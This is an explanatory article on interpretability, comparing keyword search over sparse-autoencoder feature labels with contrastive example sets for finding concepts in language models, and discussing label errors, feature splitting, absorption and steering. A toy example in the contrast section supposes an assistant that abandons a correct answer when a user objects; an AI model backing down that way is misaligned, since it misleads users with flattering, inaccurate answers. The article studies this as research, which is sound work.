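# Finding unlabelled concepts in language models: keyword search and contrastive examples

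## What it means to look for a concept inside a language model

A large language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, updates that list layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. A common task is to find whatever inside the model responds to a particular concept, such as sarcasm, a security hole in code, or a request the model is about to refuse. Once researchers have found it, they can monitor it, and often they can strengthen or weaken it and watch the output change.

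One way to find a concept is to search for it by name, which works if somebody has already attached a suitable description to the right part of the model. Another is to collect examples that show the concept and examples that do not, run the model on both, and look for differences inside the model. The second method does not require a name, so it can in principle find a concept that nobody has described.

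In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. This includes "a dog" and "the colour red", as well as regularities that the model relies on but people have no natural way to describe. They note that most research has dealt with concepts that people readily understand.

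### Activations and directions

The lists of numbers are the model's activations. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report by the team that built it. Each layer reads the current activation $h$ and adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

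The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms what has already arrived at this token. Because every layer adds to the same running total, an activation from the middle of the model can contain a good deal of information about the whole passage so far, not only about its own token.

Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those 4,096 numbers, given by a fixed vector $d$. This is the simplest assumption, and it is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds for a given concept, the dot product $d \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present at a token, and adding a multiple of $d$ to $h$ while the model runs, which researchers call steering, pushes the output towards the concept.

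The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept is best represented by a direction. There is substantial evidence against it, including concepts that the model spreads over several interacting subspaces. The weaker version, that *some* concepts are directions, has much better support, since steering along single directions often works and simple linear detectors succeed across many models. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that works may be only part of how the model represents a concept. For example, if adding one vector makes a model refuse requests, the model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

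### Why researchers moved away from single neurons

An older approach was to interpret the model one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single unit inside an MLP block that outputs one number. If each neuron represented one concept, searching for directions would be unnecessary. But researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to things with nothing obvious in common. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

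The usual explanation is superposition. The model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each concept its own axis and instead uses directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Each neuron then responds a little to many concepts. For large language models this is still a hypothesis, and a shortage of dimensions is not the only possible cause. For example, in a model with two neurons and two concepts, one concept could lie along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). These directions are exactly perpendicular and there is room for both, yet the first neuron responds to both concepts equally. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about rotated directions in general.

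In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. Cammarata suggests that much of the apparent muddle arises because neurons come to detect related patterns during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a recent Qwen model have either a single role or one overwhelmingly dominant role, although some are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the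 output as well as what makes it fire. They found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore fire on an odd mix of texts and still do something fairly coherent each time.

If these results hold up, neurons may be a better starting point than most researchers had assumed. Researchers would still have to choose between searching by name and searching by example, because searching neurons by name also requires descriptions, and comparing neuron activity across two sets of texts is as easy as comparing anything else.

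### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the work since 2023 has instead learned a set of directions from data, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations from one location in a model, usually a single layer. Its encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a long list of numbers:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ a learned offset, and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the list:

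$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $j$ is a feature. The vector $d_j$ is the feature's direction, which stays the same for every text, and $f_j$ is how active the feature is on this token. All the features together are the SAE's dictionary.

Rebuilding the activation is easy if the SAE can use thousands of features at once, and the result would explain nothing. So the training objective also includes a penalty:

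$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The second term grows with total activity, which encourages the SAE to use few features per token. (Counting the active features would be a more obvious penalty, but the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it.) Designers usually fix the length of every $d_j$ at one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the activity levels tiny and the directions long. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* enforce sparsity more directly, by keeping the 50 or 100 largest values on each token and setting the rest to zero.

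In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next most active features respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that involve "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Most of the features the team sampled did not closely match any single neuron, since for 82% of them no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3.

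Dictionaries are large. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, or 16 to 64 times the number of dimensions in the activation. Qwen3-8B alone has more than two million features across its 36 layers. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had already built larger dictionaries for a single layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their size did not make them complete. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, and the team guaranteed only that its reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

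Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have a language model write a short text label for each one, based on the passages that activate it most. They then need a way to find the few features that matter.

### Two ways to find a feature

Goodfire's Ember, an online service for inspecting and steering models through their features, offered both keyword search and contrastive examples. Goodfire launched it in December 2024 for two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The company deprecated the interface in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, which organised a conference where Goodfire had demonstrated it, but the design still illustrates both methods clearly.

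The `search` call compared a phrase with the feature labels and returned the ten best matches by default. Goodfire's documentation uses the phrase "formal writing style" as an example. The `contrast` call took two sets of conversations and returned two lists of features, one for each set, that told the sets apart. In the documentation's example, the user opens both conversations with the same greeting, and the assistant gives an ordinary polite answer in one and talks like a pirate in the other. The call used the difference between the replies to find features, without the user typing "pirate" as a query. The user could then read the features' labels, if they had any.

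The search call finds features by their labels, while the contrast call finds them from behaviour, whether or not they have useful labels. Users could also combine the two, because another call re-sorted any list of features by relevance to a typed phrase. The service is no longer available, but anyone with enough computing power can build the same two operations on the underlying SAEs, which Goodfire released openly in January 2025, as *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes.

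*Qwen-Scope* sorts the existing methods for finding features to steer into the same two groups. Its "contrastive methods" compare each feature's average activity on a set of examples that strongly show some property with its average activity on a set that does not. Its "automatic interpretation methods" start from the features and have a language model describe them. The second group covers writing labels rather than searching them, but the quality of a search depends on the quality of the labels, so the next section covers both.

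The two methods overlap somewhat in practice. Templeton and colleagues mostly looked for features by giving the model prompts about a topic, but they often added "negative" prompts to screen out features that were active for irrelevant reasons, which is a simple form of contrast. They also found that automatic labels made all their search techniques much more effective, because a label lets a researcher quickly see what a candidate feature might be.

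### Four ways a concept can lack a label

A keyword search may return nothing relevant because the model does not represent the concept. The search can also fail for four other reasons, even when the model represents the concept well. The result looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

**A feature exists, but its label is wrong or too narrow.** Shone and Dunlap give an example that uses a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B instead of an SAE feature. The neuron adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but its automatic description omits the name. A label can also be too vague to match anything. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one from the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary as "describes features or characteristics". A contrast could find such a feature because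 the comparison doesn't use labels. Search could also find it once someone writes a better label.

**A feature can exist without a label.** *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and found labels for only some of its features. Keyword search cannot return the unlabelled ones. Contrastive examples can, but they yield only an index number, which someone still has to interpret. Features that were deliberately removed can look much the same to an outside user. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with harmful content before releasing Ember. Safety researchers who wanted to study those features had to request access, whichever method they used.

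**People have no word for the concept, or would not think to use it.** Templeton and colleagues came across features that fire on a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains. Few people would think to type a description of that into a search box, so even an accurate label would not help much. Contrastive examples might help if the researcher can assemble ones that differ in the right respect. This is feasible when the concept goes with behaviour that people can observe and sort, even if they cannot explain it, but much harder when nobody suspects that there is anything to sort.

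**A concept may have no single feature that represents it.** Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts tend to be the missing ones. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Several features can still represent such a concept together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. A keyword search can at best find some of these features, and only if the searcher thinks to look for them. Comparing feature activities across two contrasting sets of examples may reveal several at once. Subtracting the model's average activation on one set from its average on the other requires no dictionary,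 so it gives a direction even if no SAE has learned a feature for the concept.

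## How search by name works and where it loses concepts

A search by name matches the query against feature labels without running the model. These labels are usually based on a few dozen snippets of text per feature. Any mistake in a label carries over into the search, and the search cannot find a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

### From activating text to a ranked list

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source labelling pipeline of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The pipeline first runs ten million tokens of general text through a model and records where each SAE feature is active. In a dictionary with about 131,000 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active on this text, so there was nothing to base their labels on. The share fell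 to 1% when the team used text closer to the SAE's training data.

The team then asks Llama 3.1 70B to label each feature with a short description of the pattern in 40 snippets of text. Each snippet is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. For a feature that was active in phrases like "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the model wrote a label about verbs and prepositions of movement, often a return or a reversal. At the prices of the time, labelling a million features this way would have cost about $200.

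The label is then scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. In the original method, simulation, a language model is given the label and predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues mostly use two simpler tests. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to pick out which of several snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scoring model uses the label to predict whether the marks are on the right tokens. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

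On a test set of about 500 features, the median label scored 74% on detection and 76% on fuzzing, compared with 51% for random labels. So a typical label is informative but leaves out a lot.

The search itself uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If $e(q)$ is the vector for the query and $e(t_j)$ the vector for the label of feature $j$, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

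$$\text{score}(q, j) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(t_j)}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(t_j)\|}$$

The search tool sorts the features by this score and shows the top few. Simpler tools look for shared words instead. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors by similarity of meaning, from models including recent versions of Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek.

Search by name returns results almost at once because the label vectors can be prepared in advance, and the researcher doesn't have to collect any examples. It works well for topics and named things. Templeton and colleagues found features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart, whose names are obvious search terms. An English query can also lead to a feature that responds to text in other languages. When the team tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several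 languages, the feature for the bridge had the highest average activity every time.

Grammatical patterns are harder to find by name. Paulo and colleagues tested roughly the reverse of this search. They used each feature's label as a query and checked whether snippets that activate the feature ranked above other snippets. The median AUROC, the chance that a random activating snippet ranks above a random non-activating one, was about 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. One feature was active on "plus" in sentences about building costs, baking and comics. Its label, which described conjunctions and logical operators, was fairly accurate, but a sentence about baking is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions, and the feature scored only 0.43.

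### Different words for the same thing

People who search for something often use a different word from the person who named it. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, measured how often this happens. When two people were asked to name the same computer command, they chose the same word between 7% and 18% of the time. To get rid of a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Even when a system accepted 20 synonyms for a command, a new user's word matched one of them only about 80% of the time. Lists of alternative names still raised success rates by a factor of three to five, according to a passage from the paper that Durusau quotes.

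Embeddings work in much the same way as a long list of alternative names, since "erase" and "delete" have similar vectors. The figures from 1987 therefore probably overstate the problem for a modern search tool. They also describe two people choosing words, whereas here a language model writes the labels, and its vocabulary may be more predictable. But similarity of meaning does not help much when the searcher and the labeller describe different aspects of the same feature. A researcher might search for "flattery" when the label describes enthusiastic adjectives in product reviews.

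Search by name can also return too many matches. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked at public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer. More than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the same label, "references to coffee", so any search based on labels must give them the same score. Yet they activated differently on a passage about coffee and had different effects when used to steer the model.

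### Labels describe a sample

A label can only describe the snippets that the labelling model receives. Many pipelines select the snippets where the feature is most active, so the label can miss text that activates the feature more weakly. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the labelling model received the top snippets for one feature and described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it received snippets from across the feature's whole range of activity, it produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 93% on detection and the narrower one 74%. Someone searching for Buffy would be unlikely to find the feature under its narrow label.

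Sampling more widely produced better labels on average, but it doesn't always help. For another feature, the top snippets gave a clear label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 89% on detection. The wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, hardly better than guessing. A researcher who depends on one particular feature may therefore get a poor label from either method.

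Templeton and colleagues argue that weak activity matters less because a feature's strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour and also match the label best. Weaker activity is often a response to related ideas. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is slightly active for other landmarks in San Francisco. Their argument is more reassuring for a researcher who wants to steer the model than for one who wants to know everything that a feature responds to.

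The length of the snippets also matters. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. For example, a feature might track how a story's narrator slowly becomes less reliable over several pages. A labelling model that received 32 tokens at a time would probably detect nothing in common between the snippets.

Labels also tend to describe individual words, partly because active tokens are marked and sometimes by design. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer labelling method for Neuronpedia, designed to produce very short labels such as "cities" and "sounds". Shorter labels can be more accurate. The older method had described the "cities" feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. But the new method often uses lists of tokens without the surrounding text, and Lin expects it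 may do worse on subtle patterns in longer texts, although he had not yet found a case.

Ronge and colleagues found several features whose labels were at the wrong level of description, such as naming a concept when the feature responds to a string of letters. The "references to coffee" feature in layer 29 is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco is active on "mor" more generally, including in "morsel" and "morals". In both cases, the labelling model probably saw mostly examples where the string and the concept appeared together.

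The error can also go the other way, with a label that names a topic when the feature depends on a phrase. One feature in layer 18 has a label about drinks, particularly wine and coffee. The word "coffee" alone does not activate it, but "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison" both do.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what a feature does once it is active, but most labels describe only what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model write about war, because the feature promotes "war" in settings where the next phrase might be "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on activating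 text would describe business competition, so a search for "war" could easily miss the feature.

They tried two ways of writing labels from a feature's effects. The cheaper one, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction $d_j$ and applies the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before this matrix. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest values in $w$ most directly and suppresses those with the lowest values. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random prompts with the feature turned up and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model writes a label from the list of tokens.

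To compare labels, the team amplified a feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model read the first feature's label and chose which of the three sets of continuations it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from the running activation between layers in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating text, 56.5% with labels from VocabProj, and 55% with labels from TokenChange. The labels based on activating text were better at predicting which texts activate a feature. Labels based on all three sources usually did best on both tests. The team warns that the test of outputs is fairly noisy.

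The differences between the labels were often large. The team compared two labels, one based on activating text and one from VocabProj, for each of 100 features:

| How the two labels compared | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The output label was a more general version of the same idea | 23% |
| They described different aspects that made sense together | 23% |
| Different, with no clear relation | 13% |

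The comparison covered only labels that had passed both the input and output tests, so agreement may be lower among features in general.

For some features, activating text reveals almost nothing. EleutherAI reported in July 2024 on a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that is active mostly on function words and punctuation. The labelling model could find no pattern until it was also given a list of the tokens that the feature promotes: "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. In later work on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that features with poor labels based on activating text tended slightly to have clearer effects on the output. A feature may therefore score low on a standard labelling test because the test covers only the text that activates it and not its effect on the output.

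Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that labels based on activating text only record correlations. They use the weights alone to calculate which tokens a feature recognises and which it promotes, then check the promoted tokens by switching the feature off. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, this changed the score of the most strongly promoted token more for a feature that promoted a coherent group of tokens than for a matched comparison feature.

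This is good evidence that the calculation picks out real effects, but by Liu and Deng's criteria, only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promoted a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on thresholds they chose partly by inspection. Many of the other features may affect later processing in ways that don't correspond to any particular word, for example by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

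### Features that miss text they should catch

A feature may not activate on some texts that fit its label, even if the label accurately describes every text that does activate it. A researcher who found a "harmful requests" feature by name and used it to detect harmful requests would then miss some of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how common this is. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. They call the fraction of new texts that activated the feature its sensitivity. The largest dictionary they studied in detail had about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features there with very good interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or less.

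When generated texts failed to activate their feature, the cause was mostly the feature rather than bad examples. In a blind test, people rated 62 of these failed texts mixed with real activating texts and unrelated ones. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts.

Most features in the study had high sensitivity, and the average in the million-feature dictionaries was between 0.85 and 0.87. But the study left out features that were rare or that stopped activating on shortened examples, which removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. The results therefore apply mainly to common, relatively simple features, and sensitivity could be lower for the rest.

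Tian and colleagues kept labels out of the process because, in early experiments, the generated texts became less likely to activate a feature when its automatic label was added to the examples in the prompt. They think this happened because labels are sometimes too general. EleutherAI ran a harsher version of this test in 2024, using a language model to write new texts from the label alone. For a significant fraction of labels, the texts did not activate the feature.

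#### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their dictionary of one million features, two in the one with four million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. Someone who searches for "San Francisco" in the largest dictionary may find several of the eleven and not realise that others exist.

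Labels don't necessarily show how the pieces differ, either. Ronge and colleagues found five features in layer 18 with labels related to coffee, such as café culture, coffee's cultural significance, and drinks including wine. They chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each set. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets.

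A related problem, absorption, can stop a broad feature from activating on some of the concepts it should cover. Suppose a model represents algebra as the sum of a general mathematics direction $p$ and an algebra-specific direction $c$, which are perpendicular and both of length one. An SAE could reconstruct the activation $p + c$ with a mathematics feature and an algebra feature, each with an activity of 1. The usual sparsity penalty, which adds up the activity, would then be 2. Alternatively, the algebra feature could have the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstruct the activation alone with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The mathematics feature is then active on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, even though "mathematics" still looks like a good label for it.

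Standard SAEs are bad at learning one feature for all words that begin with a given letter, because features for particular words absorb parts of it. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) tried a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from smaller portions of its dictionary as well as from the whole. One of its features was active on all 427 words beginning with "z" in a list of English Scrabble words. Lin noted that this did not solve absorption in general. Tian and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs, like the other six designs they tested, became less sensitive as their dictionaries grew.

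#### Concepts missing from the dictionary

A dictionary may not contain a feature for a concept that the model knows, as in the London boroughs example. Templeton and colleagues found features for about 60% of the boroughs. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt that named it, had a language model label the five most active features, and asked a person whether any label specifically identified the borough. A borough with a feature but a poor label would therefore have counted as missing, so the 60% is a rough guide to what a search by name could have found and may underestimate what the dictionary contained.

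To find how common a concept must be to get its own feature, the team examined 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

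A larger dictionary has more of the concepts a researcher might search for, but it also splits more features. Tian and colleagues found that its features are also less sensitive, and so somewhat less reliable, on average. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

### Steering with labelled features

Ronge and colleagues tested whether labelled features are good enough to control a model, as Anthropic's researchers had shown in selected cases. They replicated the basic result. They chose a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the model continued with margaritas and mojitos without steering, but wrote about coffee when they turned the feature up. Features for sadness, hypothetical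 statements and lists also behaved roughly in line with their labels.

Other features were less predictable. Turning up the only tennis feature in layer 16 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model mentioned tennis only when the team doubled the strength. A feature about coffee and health made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar started to break down. A feature labelled as pigeons and "airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

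A few labels looked entirely wrong. One feature, labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", was active on almost 97% of tokens. A search for "climate change" could easily rank this feature near the top, and the user couldn't tell from the label that it was wrong.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on what a feature seems to represent and more on whether they can predict its effects. Their evidence is a set of examples from one fairly small model and one family of SAEs, and they don't estimate how often labels fail. They argue that even a few failures are worrying if safety depends on the method, especially when the failures are easy to find. That standard is reasonable for an automatic control system but probably too strict for search, where a researcher can inspect and test several candidates before relying on any of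 them. Inaccurate labels also don't fully explain the unpredictable steering, because even an accurate label wouldn't tell a researcher how far to turn a feature up.

### What better labels can repair

Several of these problems come from the labelling process, and researchers have already reduced some of them. Sampling snippets from the whole range of a feature's activity usually makes labels less narrow. Adding the tokens that a feature promotes helps with features that mainly affect the output. In Lin's example, Neuronpedia's older method labelled a feature "citation numbers". The newer method labelled it "say 8", because the most active token was always followed immediately by the number 8.

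Writing several labels and keeping the best one helps too. The research group Transluce does this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using simulation scores to choose. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the chosen labels predicted what activates a neuron with 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for ordinary labels. A search tool could also store several labels for each feature, such as one for its inputs and another for its outputs, which would give the searcher's word more chances to match.

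Using a better labelling model seems to help less. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to human-written labels. This suggests that the labeller's ability was not the main limit, at least with short snippets. Current models are much stronger and can read far longer passages, so the result might differ now if the pipeline gave them more context.

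Output-based methods can produce labels for some features that seemed to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had never been active on Neuronpedia's sample of text, and built new prompts from the tokens associated with each feature's output. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the running activation between layers, but only 9% of those from the MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts were very short, often just the marker for the start of a text and one token. Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they work poorly for features that individual tokens don't express well, such as a feature for position in a text.

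Better labels cannot make a feature activate on text it misses, restore the part of a broad feature that a narrower one absorbed, or describe a feature the dictionary never learned. Fixing these problems requires changes to the SAE, and the changes tried so far have helped only partly. When a concept is split across several features, better labels could make it clearer that those features belong together.

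Neuronpedia also offers a search that doesn't use labels, called "Search via Inference". The user types a passage, and the site runs it through the model and returns the features most active on it. This can find a feature with a bad label or none at all. But the passage also activates features for its grammar, topic and format, and some features are active on almost everything. Lin added filters for features that are active too often and for the marker at the start of a text, because both were crowding out more useful results. With only one passage, the search still can't distinguish features for the property the user had in mind from the others that remain.

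## How a contrast between examples picks out a concept

To isolate one property of a passage, a researcher needs a second passage that differs in that property but is otherwise similar. Subtracting the model's representation of one passage from its representation of the other removes what the passages share and leaves what comes from their difference.

### Why subtraction works

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present:

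$$h(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $x$ is an example, $z_j(x)$ is the strength of concept $j$ in it, $d_j$ is the direction for that concept, and $b$ is a constant offset. Suppose the examples in set A show some behaviour and those in set B do not. The directions and the offset are the same for every example, so taking the average over set A only averages the strengths:

$$\bar h_A = \sum_j \bar z_{j,A}\, d_j + b$$

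The same is true for set B. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means:

$$\bar h_A - \bar h_B = \sum_j (\bar z_{j,A} - \bar z_{j,B})\, d_j$$

The offset cancels, and so does any concept whose average strength is the same in both sets, even if it is the strongest concept in every example. Concepts whose average strength differs remain, in proportion to the difference. To calculate the left-hand side, a researcher needs only the activations and a record of which set each example belongs to, not the concepts' directions or names.

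Some of the numbers in brackets will often be negative, because set B also contains things that set A lacks. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) studied a contrast for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, in Gemma 2 2B. It found that 51.2% of the SAE features active on either set were more active on the set without the behaviour.

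The equation can also miss a concept because it compares only averages. If the concept moves the activation one way along $d_j$ in half of set A and the opposite way in the other half, the average may be the same as in set B, and the difference in means along $d_j$ will then be zero.

### A small example

A toy model has three numbers per activation, no offset and three concepts. The concepts' directions are (0, 0, 1) for cooking, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for backing down and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) for apologising. Backing down means that the assistant abandons a correct answer because the user objects. A researcher knows none of these directions and has only two sets of conversations about cooking. In set A the assistant backs down, and in set B it keeps its correct answer despite the user's objection.

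| Concept | Average strength in set A | Average strength in set B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Backing down | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Apologising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying each strength by its direction and adding the results gives an average activation of (0.8, 1.9, 3) for set A and (−0.4, 0.3, 3) for set B. The difference is (1.2, 1.6, 0), which is twice the direction for backing down and contains no cooking component, even though cooking was the strongest concept in both sets.

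Now suppose the assistant also apologises more in set A, so the average strength of apologising there is 2 instead of 0.5. The average for set A becomes (−0.4, 2.8, 3), and the difference becomes (0, 2.5, 0). This is a mixture of 2 parts backing down and 1.5 parts apologising. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the direction for backing down and 0.6 with the direction for apologising.

The researcher can't tell from the vector (0, 2.5, 0) that it is a mixture. Steering with it would make the model both back down and apologise. A detector that used it would respond to an assistant that apologised for the confusion and then repeated its correct answer. Apologising is now a confound, which the researcher could remove by changing the examples. For instance, they could add conversations to set B in which the assistant apologises but holds its ground, until apologies are equally common in both sets.

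Even without a systematic confound, two sets of different conversations chosen at random will not match perfectly. One will have slightly more cooking by luck, for example. If a concept's strength has a standard deviation of $s$ across examples, and each set has $n$ examples, the chance difference between the sets' averages is typically about $s\sqrt{2/n}$. This is a fifth of $s$ with 50 examples per set, and less than a twentieth with 1,000.

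Pairing the examples also helps, because it makes the two sets more alike. If every conversation in set A has a partner in set B that starts with the same question, the question cancels out within each pair. Pairing doesn't change the arithmetic, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Early versions of this method used very few examples. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and used the difference to steer the model. In GPT-2 XL, a small older model from OpenAI, they made a vector from "weddings" and a blank prompt. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about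 2% without it.

With a single pair, everything that differs between the two prompts ends up in the vector. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in their spelling and in the phrases they usually appear in, and there are no other pairs to average this out. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters. In one question, a user wants to make the model use more slang, and the answers are to consent or refuse. The team averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter over all the pairs.

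The two halves of each pair differ only in that letter, so they are about as closely matched as two texts can be. But the letter is a confound in any single pair, because "A" and "B" are different tokens. Mayne and colleagues, who used the same method, describe the simple solution of randomly choosing which letter goes with the behaviour. With the 340 pairs in their corrigibility dataset, random assignment typically leaves about 5% of the difference between the letters, and an exactly even split would leave none.

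Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations separated by letter in every layer, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model.

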